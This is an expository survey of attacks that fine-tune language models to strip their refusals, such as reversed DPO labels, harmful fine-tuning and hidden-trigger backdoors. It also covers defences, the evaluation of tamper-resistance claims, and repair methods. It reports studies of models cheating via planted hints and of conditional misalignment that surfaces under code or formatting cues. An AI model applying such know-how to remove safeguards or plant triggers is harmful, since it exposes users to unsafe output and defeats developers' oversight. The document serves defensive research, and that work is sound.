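| Harmful examples behind a trigger, trigger present | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Harmless dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

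The figures are attack success rates, averaged over three runs. Performance dropped by less than two points on five of six harmless tasks. On the sixth, school mathematics with Llama 2, accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

Both groups tested supervised fine-tuning, so a company that offers DPO fine-tuning would have to adapt these constraints to preference pairs and retest them. DPO's reference model is a poor substitute for the constraints because it limits the margin of the whole answer, and a change in the first few tokens alone can produce most of that margin.

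Both methods also assume that the provider knows which behaviour to protect, and SafeGrad needs a small set of trusted examples. A developer who suspects that hostile annotators labelled some of the safety data has less reliable information. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* therefore proposes a defence that assumes only an upper limit on the number of reversed labels and doesn't need any labels known to be clean.

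### Inspecting the data and testing the result

Screening uploads for harmful text does little to help a provider catch reversed pairs. A safety pair and its reversal contain the same prompt and the same two answers, so any filter that rejects harmful text rejects both. Only the labels differ, and even they don't settle whether an upload is harmful, because developers legitimately prefer a helpful answer to a refusal when a model has become too cautious, for instance about medicines or chemistry homework.

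Such a filter would also pass harmless text that weakens refusals, including the ten innocuous preference pairs in the ICML 2026 experiments and the dialogue summaries in the table above. The summaries raised Llama 2's attack success rate from 1.5% to 23.4%.

One response is to judge the dataset as a whole. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) describes a method that weights each customer example so that the weighted dataset is close to a few dozen trusted examples and far from a public collection of harmful ones. The provider then trains only on the examples with the highest weights. The method measures distance using the original model's internal representations, so it can catch examples that resemble harmful ones but contain no harmful words. However, it compares examples that each have a single answer, and would need changes to tell a reversed pair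 from the same pair labelled correctly.

A test of the finished model doesn't depend on spotting an attack in the data, but it has to include harmful requests, because checking that the customer's task still works won't reveal the problem. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on sentiment data with a growing share of harmful examples, task accuracy hardly changed while the rate of harmful replies rose substantially.

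Even a test with harmful requests can miss a hidden trigger. Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on a mix of refusals and harmful answers, with the harmful answers given only when a trigger was present. Afterwards, 2.0% of attacks succeeded without the trigger and 82.3% with it. Their constrained loss reduced the success rate with the trigger to 1.9%, and it didn't require finding the trigger. This is a good reason to combine a constraint on training with a test afterwards.

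### Deeper refusals

A developer who plans to release weights can try to make refusals harder to remove. If safety training is shallow, the obvious remedy is to teach the model to refuse even after its reply has started with harmful content. Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat to refuse 256 harmful requests, and in about half of the training examples they put the opening of a harmful answer before the refusal. They also included ordinary instructions, paired with answers the model had given before this fine-tuning, so that it would keep its other behaviour.

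The treated model was much more resistant to attacks during use. When the experimenters supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 4.5% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the original. An attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt worked on 19.0% of AdvBench requests, down from 65.6%. In a general comparison against a fixed older model, the treated model's win rate was slightly lower than the original's, at 49.5% compared with 51.8%.

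The gain was smaller against further training. The treated model lost less safety when the experimenters fine-tuned it on harmless data. Fine-tuning it on harmful data could still undo its safety, though with a lower success rate than before in several cases.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, extended the idea with reinforcement learning. Their method, PEARL, starts some practice answers partway through a bad one and rewards the model for recovering. They tested it on models they had trained to misbehave, including some that cheated on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint. In GPT-OSS-20B, PEARL cut the rate of cheating from 70.3% to 2.0%. Plain supervised correction cut it to 5.9%, and supervised training on recovery examples cut it to 8.4%.

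He and colleagues then resumed training, sometimes on the original bad data and sometimes on 6,000 harmless reasoning examples. PEARL kept the behaviour suppressed better than the alternatives in most settings, but plain supervised correction held up better in the smaller Qwen3 4B after a large amount of renewed training on cheating. They present PEARL as a way for developers to remove an unwanted behaviour that they have noticed, and don't claim that it stops an adversary. The tests concerned cheating and the side effects of insecure code, so they are only indirect evidence about refusals.

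### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, had the developer attack the model during its own training. Their method, TAR, repeatedly copies the current model, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would, measures how unsafe the copy has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack does less harm. In symbols, it minimises

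$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The first term is the safety loss after an attack, averaged over several kinds of attack. The second keeps the model useful on ordinary text. For refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues chose the DPO loss as $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$, which is low if the attacked copy still prefers the refusal. The simulated attacks used supervised fine-tuning, so the training didn't prepare the model specifically for reversed pairs.

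In TAR's main test, Tamirisa and colleagues suppressed a model's knowledge related to weapons, tried to restore it with up to 26 attacks, and measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions where guessing scores 25%. They reported resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined another version of the claim, which covered 28 attacks and up to 5,000 steps, and described the reported benefit for refusals as only marginal.

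A re-test of TAR on Llama 3 8B used the original code and three of the original attacks. The only important change was running each attack five times with different random seeds, which alter things like the order of the examples. The original results fell within the range of the new ones, but the most successful run of each attack raised accuracy on the biosecurity questions above 60%, close to the level of the model before TAR. The original paper had reported two of the three attacks as complete failures.

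Switching to a widely used training program made the attacks even more reliable, as did a small change in how the step size varied during training. TAR seems to have worked partly by making the first few steps of an attack unstable, so an attack that got through them recovered the knowledge. The protection was also weak against LoRA, which the original paper reported but did not emphasise.

Qi, Wei and colleagues also re-tested representation noising, or RepNoise, from a separate 2024 paper also led by Rosati. It pushes the model's internal activity on harmful questions and answers towards random noise, so that later training should have little to build on. The original paper reported that a treated Llama 2 7B Chat still refused over 90% of harmful questions after an attack with up to 10,000 examples. The original code presented those examples in a fixed order, and Qi, Wei and colleagues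 shuffled them. At two of three step sizes, the worst of five runs then left the model almost as harmful as an attack on the unprotected model did.

Qi, Wei and colleagues also tested whether RepNoise or TAR had removed the information. When they fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples, it regained much of its ability to answer harmful questions. Training the TAR model on general biology text, which the method was supposed to leave alone, largely restored the suppressed scores. Neither dataset could have taught the models the missing information, so they must still have contained it.

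TAR also reduced the model's usefulness more than its first tests showed. An updated version resisted one measurement trick better but became too cautious about benign biology questions. The TAR model did notably worse than the original on a wider range of tasks.

### Giving the reward nothing to work with

*Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, 2025) proposed a defence against reinforcement learning attacks only. These attacks sample several answers to a prompt, score them, and make the higher-scoring answers more probable. If every answer is an equally short refusal, the scores are the same and training has nothing to reinforce. Cao therefore rewarded models for refusing briefly and penalised any explanation, even in a refusal, because explanations can contain details that an attacker's scoring might favour.

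Cao's attack raised the harmfulness scores of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from 0–2 to 7–9 out of 10 within 50 steps. Models trained with the defence still scored 2 or below after 200 steps. Cao, an independent researcher, tested the defence against his own attack on 20 new prompts in each of two subject areas. The defence needed a separate set of 60 to 80 training prompts for each kind of harm, so it covers only the kinds the developer has anticipated.

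The protection lasts longer when exceptions are rarer. Suppose a treated model gives a slightly informative answer once in 10,000 replies. An attack that samples 16 answers at each of 200 steps collects 3,200 answers and has about a 27% chance of finding at least one that is informative. An attack ten times as long would have about a 96% chance of finding one, which it could then reward.

Cao argues that preference-based attacks would also have no signal to use. That seems wrong for reversed DPO, because the attacker supplies the harmful answer as text and doesn't need the model to produce it. A uniform refusal might help the attacker, since the rejected answers would all follow one pattern. The defence also makes refusals less useful to users, because a bare refusal gives no reason and no safer alternative.

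### Leaving the knowledge out

All the methods described so far leave the harmful capability in the weights. Filtering the pretraining data is meant to keep the model from acquiring it. If an attacker removes the refusals of a model trained this way, it will comply with harmful requests but lack the knowledge to fulfill them, so the attacker would have to train it on the subject.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, is the best-known test of the idea. They filtered the training text and reported that the resulting models resisted fine-tuning attacks of up to 10,000 steps. Earlier defences have withstood several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. An undated essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that 10,000 steps cost about $200 on the filtered models. Those models were small, and the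 essay's author knew of no rigorous study of how the cost of breaking any safeguard grows with model size.

Partial filtering may achieve little. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity text from the training data of its open-weight gpt-oss models, cutting several biology-related datasets by about half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, an OpenAI model whose data had not gone through the same reduction, and found that the two scored similarly on biology tests. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but the result is easy to believe because a fact that appears in both halves of a dataset remains when one half is removed.

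Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, the most expensive stage, so a developer can't add it to a finished model. It suits narrow, specialised knowledge but offers little against threats, harassment or fraud, which need mostly general knowledge and fluent writing. A filtered model can still use information that somebody pastes into the prompt or that it finds with a search tool.

### How hard did the tester try?

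A claim that a model resists tampering covers every attack its users might try, and no test can run them all. Qi, Wei and colleagues suggest copying how laboratories certify safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert using a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes, and it doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. A developer could likewise state the training methods, number of steps, amount of data and budget that the test allowed.

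Existing tests assume attackers with very different resources. Tamirisa and colleagues gave the example of a reasonable attacker who fine-tunes for 500 steps, while Wallace and colleagues assumed one with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. A safeguard might count as resistant in the first test but not in the second.

The attacks also have to differ from one another. Of the 28 attacks that Tamirisa and colleagues ran, 20 used the same fine-tuning approach on the same dataset with different settings. Averaging the results can hide a failure. If 27 attacks leave a model at 25% accuracy and one raises it to 65%, the average is 26.4%, which is close to guessing. An attacker would use the attack that worked, so the worst result matters more than the average.

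Repetition matters for the same reason. If an attack succeeds in one run out of five, a tester who runs it once will probably see it fail. An attacker who runs it five times has a 67% chance of at least one success, and ten runs raise that to 89%.

Tests of a model that might be attacked with reversed pairs should include DPO, ORPO, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, since a model can resist one method but not another. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that even these tests are incomplete, because people who run a model themselves can change its prompts or internal activity without any training, using far fewer resources.

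The way a tester asks the questions can affect a model's score as much as an attack does. An early version of the TAR model scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions in the standard format. When Qi, Wei and colleagues put the same questions in the chat format that the model was built for and read its whole reply instead of its first token, it scored above 45% without any attack.

### When a failed DPO attack looks like robustness

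Llama2-Chat 7B kept its refusals on AdvBench after reversed DPO but lost nearly all of them after supervised fine-tuning. A developer who ran only the DPO test might have concluded that the model resists reversal.

A DPO attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's defences, such as the setting of β. The simplified growth equation given earlier, $m + e^m = 1 + \beta^2 t$, shows how large this effect can be. If a model initially complies 1% of the time, every label prefers compliance, and the tester stops when compliance reaches 50%, the log-odds of compliance must rise by $\log 99$, or about 4.6.

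| β | Margin at 50% compliance | Training time needed, in arbitrary units |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.2 | 2,452 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 103 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 104 |

A test with a fixed budget of 200 units would break this imaginary model at three of the four settings and leave it looking safe at the fourth. The attack works best at a middle value of β, because a high β makes the loss shrink early and a low β weakens every update. Real networks won't follow these numbers, but a tester who tries a single β and a single length of training can't tell whether the model is resistant or the attack was badly tuned.

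Even a well-tuned run needs more than an attack success rate to interpret it. The rate can stay low in several quite different situations.

| What the tester finds after reversed DPO | Reading |
|---|---|
| The margin on the training pairs has hardly moved | The attack barely trained the model, so the result says little about resistance |
| The margin is large, but the model refuses in other words | The model learned the pairs without losing the behaviour; another method may still remove it |
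| Refusals have gone, but few replies are harmful | Probability moved to evasions or broken text, so the refusals did not survive |
| Few replies are harmful and general ability has collapsed | The attack damaged the model, which also lowers the rate |

To tell these cases apart, one needs to record the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers separately, read some of the replies, and test the model's general ability. It also helps to run the same attack on a model known to be vulnerable to it, such as Baichuan2-Chat 7B. If reversed DPO fails on that model too, the resistance test is probably at fault.

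Testing a model only at the end of fine-tuning can also mislead, because the model may become harmful early in the run and then lose its competence, so that by the end it neither refuses nor gives useful harmful answers. *TamperTest*, a testing framework, measures safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning and combines the results in one score, the tamper resistance integral. A single score makes models easier to compare, but a developer deciding whether to release a model would still want to see the results at the worst point in the run.

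### Testing what is left after the refusals go

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company instead assumed that a determined attacker would remove the refusals, and asked how dangerous the model would then be. They called the procedure malicious fine-tuning and applied it to a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

First they used reinforcement learning that rewarded answers to unsafe prompts. With mild tuning, refusals fell to nearly 0% and scores on a general science test held up. They did not use reversed pairs, but the result answers the question for this model, because a capable attacker could remove its safety training. Then they trained the model to be more skilled in biology and, separately, in computer security, using web browsing, specialist data and OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software.

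On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20%. After the malicious training, the model scored above the experts. A developer who had reported only the first score would have shown that the model refused the questions, but not how much it knew. On tests of finding errors in laboratory protocols, the model still scored below the experts after the malicious training.

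In computer security, by contrast, removing refusals gained nothing because the original model never refused these tasks. Extra training raised scores on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error. On simulated networks that required a chain of steps, every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues blamed general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too soon.

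Overall, the trained model was weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below its "High" danger level. In biology, it was only slightly ahead of other open models. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss, but they apply to models from mid-2025. A newer model could be much more capable of harm once its refusals are removed.

The researchers acknowledge several limits of the study. They used little training data and basic tools, and they did not try further pretraining on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Each of these could make the estimate too low. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, which probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

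Few developers publish anything comparable. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no evidence in public disclosures that the developers of leading open-weight models test them comprehensively with safeguards removed. It also noted that Meta generally gives no quantitative estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in comparing a new model with existing ones. If every developer shows only that its model is slightly more capable than the last open one, a series of releases could bring open models to a dangerous level without any single release looking like the cause. They recommend judging the absolute level of risk as well.

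## Can ordinary safety training repair a reversed model?

Ordinary safety training can bring back refusals, in some tests with no more data than it took to remove them. In one study, a single example was enough. The results depend heavily on the safety data, though, and a repaired model can be less useful than the original or still misbehave on prompts that resemble the attack data.

### Six repairs for six kinds of damage

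After their removal experiments, Zhang and colleagues tried to repair the models they had attacked. They had attacked Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with six fine-tuning methods, and they retrained each resulting copy with each of the same six methods, for 36 combinations per model. The supervised methods trained the models to imitate safe answers, while DPO and ORPO used pairs with the safe answer chosen. A defender usually doesn't know what data an attacker used, so they took the safety data from two public preference datasets, with 950 pairs from safe-rlhf covering 19 categories of harm and 500 pairs from hh-rlhf covering ten.

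On Llama 3.1, DPO restored safety best except in the copies attacked with LoRA and QLoRA. Zhang and colleagues don't explain these exceptions. The degree of unsafety can't be the whole reason, because DPO still worked best on the copies attacked with ORPO and AdaLoRA, which were at least as unsafe. LoRA and QLoRA had also lowered Llama 3.1's general test scores more than the other attacks had, so they may have changed the model in ways that training on DPO's pairs did not undo.

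DPO also generally lowered Llama 3.1's usefulness more than the other repairs did, although another method could do more damage when paired with the wrong dataset. Retraining the IA3-attacked copy with LoRA on hh-rlhf cut its average score on the general tests from 77.5 to 55.8. Gemma 2's scores hardly changed under any repair.

Some repairs made a model less safe. On Llama 3.1, this happened with some of the copies attacked by IA3 and DPO, which had little damage to repair. On Gemma 2, only ORPO had removed most of the refusals, and retraining the other copies with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO raised the share of unsafe replies. This may be because the preferred answer in these datasets is only the more benign of two, and may engage with the question. A model that nearly always refuses could learn from such answers to refuse less often.

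The safe-rlhf data worked better than hh-rlhf. With hh-rlhf, none of the four supervised methods lowered the unsafe share by more than 20 points on the Llama copies attacked with LoRA, QLoRA or AdaLoRA. Zhang and colleagues credit the safe-rlhf sample's broader coverage and larger size, but the two samples also differ in their text, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference mattered. The dataset seemed to determine which kinds of harm remained after repair, since the models had similar profiles across the ten test categories whichever method had repaired them.

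### Why would DPO repair better than it removes?

DPO was the best method for restoring refusals but a weak one for removing them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to the data. Safety datasets contain more varied answers than the attack pairs, whose refusals are templated. In their view, a method that imitates varied answers token by token learns surface wording, while DPO learns the underlying preference and generalises better.

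The DPO loss treats safe and harmful text alike, so it gives no reason to expect an asymmetry. The reference model doesn't help the defender either, because in these repairs it was a frozen copy of the attacked model. The difference must therefore come from the data, the model's starting point or how the experimenters score success.

The way attacks and repairs are scored could explain much of this. An attack succeeds only if the model writes a harmful answer, but a repair succeeds if the model writes anything else. Suppose an attacked model gives a particular harmful answer 75% of the time, a particular refusal 20% of the time and something else 5% of the time. DPO with $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds of the refusal over the harmful answer by nine. As before, it can do this in different ways.

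| | This refusal | This harmful answer | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 20% | 75% | 5% |
| The refusal gains | 67.1% | 27.9% | 5% |
| The harmful answer loses | 20% | 8.3% | 71.7% |

The DPO loss is the same for both outcomes. If the other replies are harmless, a judge who counts unsafe replies will prefer the last row, even though the model refuses no more often than it did before repair. DPO also looks weak as a way to remove refusals because its loss doesn't distinguish between such outcomes.

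This would also fit the loss of usefulness on Llama 3.1, if some of the probability went to evasive or poor replies. DPO doesn't always cause this loss, since Gemma 2 kept its usefulness. The explanation is untested because the published scores don't separate refusals from other safe replies. DPO with correct labels can also weaken refusals, as it did when Razin and colleagues tried to strengthen them.

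Another result fits the explanation based on data. Zhang and colleagues repaired Llama 3.1 with ORPO more effectively when they used the attack pairs with the labels swapped back than when they used either public dataset. The chosen answers in the swapped pairs were explicit refusals, which are easy to imitate. A direct test would run DPO and ORPO in both directions on the same pairs, but Zhang and colleagues used only ORPO for the repair with swapped pairs.

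### Five rounds of removal and repair

People copy, retrain and republish open models, so a model's safety training may be removed and restored several times. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with five rounds of training on Llama 3.1. In each round, they used ORPO to remove refusals with the attack pairs and then to restore them with safe-rlhf. They merged each LoRA correction into the weights before training the next one, so each round started from a model that contained all the earlier changes.

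Over the five rounds, each removal tended to produce a lower share of unsafe replies than the one before, and each repair tended to leave a higher share. General test scores declined modestly. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the unsafe share would eventually stabilize.

With hh-rlhf, the first repair lowered the share of unsafe responses only from 74% to 63%. In later rounds, neither removal nor repair changed the model much, and the share stayed at about 77%.

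Swapping the labels of the attack pairs gave the best repairs, but it still did not return the model to its earlier state. The gap between removal and repair narrowed in the same way. The exact cancellation in the two-answer example doesn't apply here, because these rounds used ORPO and unanimous labels, and nothing in that setup would make the second run exactly reverse the first.

The experiment covers one model and one method, so DPO, the better repairer, might have held up differently. Gong and colleagues report a more durable repair from a method called self-supervised representation defense (SSRD). It gives harmful instructions to the fine-tuned model and to the original, and trains the fine-tuned model to represent them internally as the original does:

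$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSRD}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{distance}\big(e_i,\; e_i^{\text{orig}}\big),$$

where $e_i$ and $e_i^{\text{orig}}$ are the two models' representations of instruction $i$. SSRD needs no answers, harmful or safe. Gong and colleagues found it the most effective defence for closed models, even after several rounds of attack and repair. It has a fixed target, which may be why it lasted better, since every repair aims at the same original model. ORPO trains on the pairs alone, and damage from earlier rounds can accumulate.

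### Repair with one example

In experiments by Guo, Chen and colleagues, ten safety examples repaired the damage to a model's safety from training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Most of the reported general test scores for the repaired Llama 3.1 models changed by less than four points, but one version lost more than ten points on a reading test. Because harmless data caused the safety damage, these results are weaker evidence about recovery from a deliberate attack.

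Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, claim full recovery from deliberate attacks with one example. They first collected 256 harmful requests in 11 categories and had Llama 2 7B Chat write refusals to them. An algorithm then searched this pool for the example whose use in training best satisfied two aims at once:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{orig}} \,\|\, \pi_w)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{tuned}} \,\|\, \pi_w)\big].$$

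Here $w$ is the selected example, $\pi_w$ is the model after training on it, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence. The first term keeps the repaired model close to the original on harmful requests, and the second keeps it close to the fine-tuned model on the customer's task. The full objective also has a small term that stabilises the search. The selected example was a general question about getting past security checks, paired with a two-sentence refusal.

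The table gives attack success rates on 330 harmful requests for models attacked with 100 harmful examples.

| Model | Before the attack | After the attack | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

GPT-4.1 needed ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's service accepts. Repair returned the models' rate of complying with harmful requests to roughly its starting level or slightly below, which for Mistral was still one in six. The result held when the attack used 1,000 harmful examples, and when the attacker trained the model to answer the repair question itself harmfully. Scores on the customer's task, such as writing database queries, fell by at most half a point.

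The choice of safety example made a large difference. After an attacked Llama 2 model was trained on any one of three general refusals, at most 0.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 16.4% after a refusal about malware and 15.2% after one about financial advice. Adding more safety examples improved safety only slightly and noticeably lowered task scores.

Zhang, He and colleagues attribute the result to the low-rank safety gradient, which lets one refusal point in nearly the same direction as many. They also prove that, under certain assumptions about the loss, gradient descent gets within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest loss in a number of steps of order

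$$r\,\frac{\ell}{\mu}\,\log\frac{\mathcal{L}_0-\mathcal{L}^*}{\varepsilon}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_0$ and $\mathcal{L}^*$ are the starting and lowest loss, $\ell$ limits how sharply the loss curves, $\mu$ measures how steeply it falls towards its minimum, and $r$ is the effective number of curved directions. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula. Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes over the example. But the proof concerns the training loss, and a low loss on one refusal doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse other requests. The evidence that it does comes from the experiments.

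All the attacks in these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so nobody has shown that one example repairs a model attacked with reversed pairs. The usefulness tests covered database queries, mathematics, summaries and general knowledge, but not harmless requests that sound dangerous. Training repeatedly on one refusal could make a model refuse too many of those requests. In a related experiment, adding too much of the safety direction directly to the weights caused this kind of over-refusal.

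A printed sample also shows that the repaired Llama 3.1 did not return to its original way of refusing. The original model had explained why a request was illegal and dangerous, while the repaired one declined in one sentence and told the user to follow safety guidelines, much like the example it had trained on.

One example often did more than 950 pairs, partly because the two studies used different tests. Untouched Llama 3.1 gave unsafe replies to 35% of the questions that Zhang and colleagues used, but complied with only 1.5% of the requests in the one-example study, so a repair was much less likely to look complete on Zhang and colleagues' test. The single example was also an explicit refusal, chosen with the original model's help, while the public pairs offered a wider range of safe answers. An explicit refusal is probably the better training signal if the only goal is to make the model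 refuse again.

### What a clean test can miss

A repaired model that refuses standard test requests may still behave badly in some contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to write insecure code without warning the user, which can also make a model give harmful or dishonest answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. After this repair, models could pass the standard test questions and still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code.

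The cue that brings out misaligned answers can be as simple as a formatting instruction. In a related experiment, researchers mixed insecure code and harmless conversations in one dataset instead of training on one and then the other. When 20% of the dataset was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when the system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string.

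These experiments tested repairs for bad advice and deception, not lost refusals, and used ordinary conversations as the repair data. The single-example repair did better against a planted trigger phrase, lowering Llama 3.1's attack success rate with the trigger from 92.7% to zero. But the experimenters knew the phrase and could test for it. Someone repairing a stranger's model doesn't know what it was trained on, so they can't be sure which prompts to try.

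### Who can use repair

Zhang and colleagues had in mind a company that wants to deploy a model someone else has modified. If the company knows what the original model was and doesn't need the modifications, it can download the original from the developer instead. Repair makes sense when the modified model has a skill worth keeping. The Gemma 2 results suggest testing the modified model first, because retraining a model that still refuses harmful requests can make it less safe.

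A company that hosts fine-tuning is better placed to repair a model because it has the original and can test the result before anyone uses it. Cost has been one reason not to do this after every job, but on Llama 2 the single-example repair added about a minute of GPU time. *Panacea* (2025) describes another repair for the same stage. Adding purely random changes to a fine-tuned model's weights can undo harmful behaviour, but it also makes the model worse at the customer's task, so the method optimises the changes to limit that loss. Any such repair may also undo changes the customer made for good reasons, such as reducing refusals on medical questions.

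Repair depends on the cooperation of whoever controls the copy. The developer of an open model could publish a repaired version, but people who want the unsafe copy would keep using it, and anyone could remove the safety training from the repaired version too.
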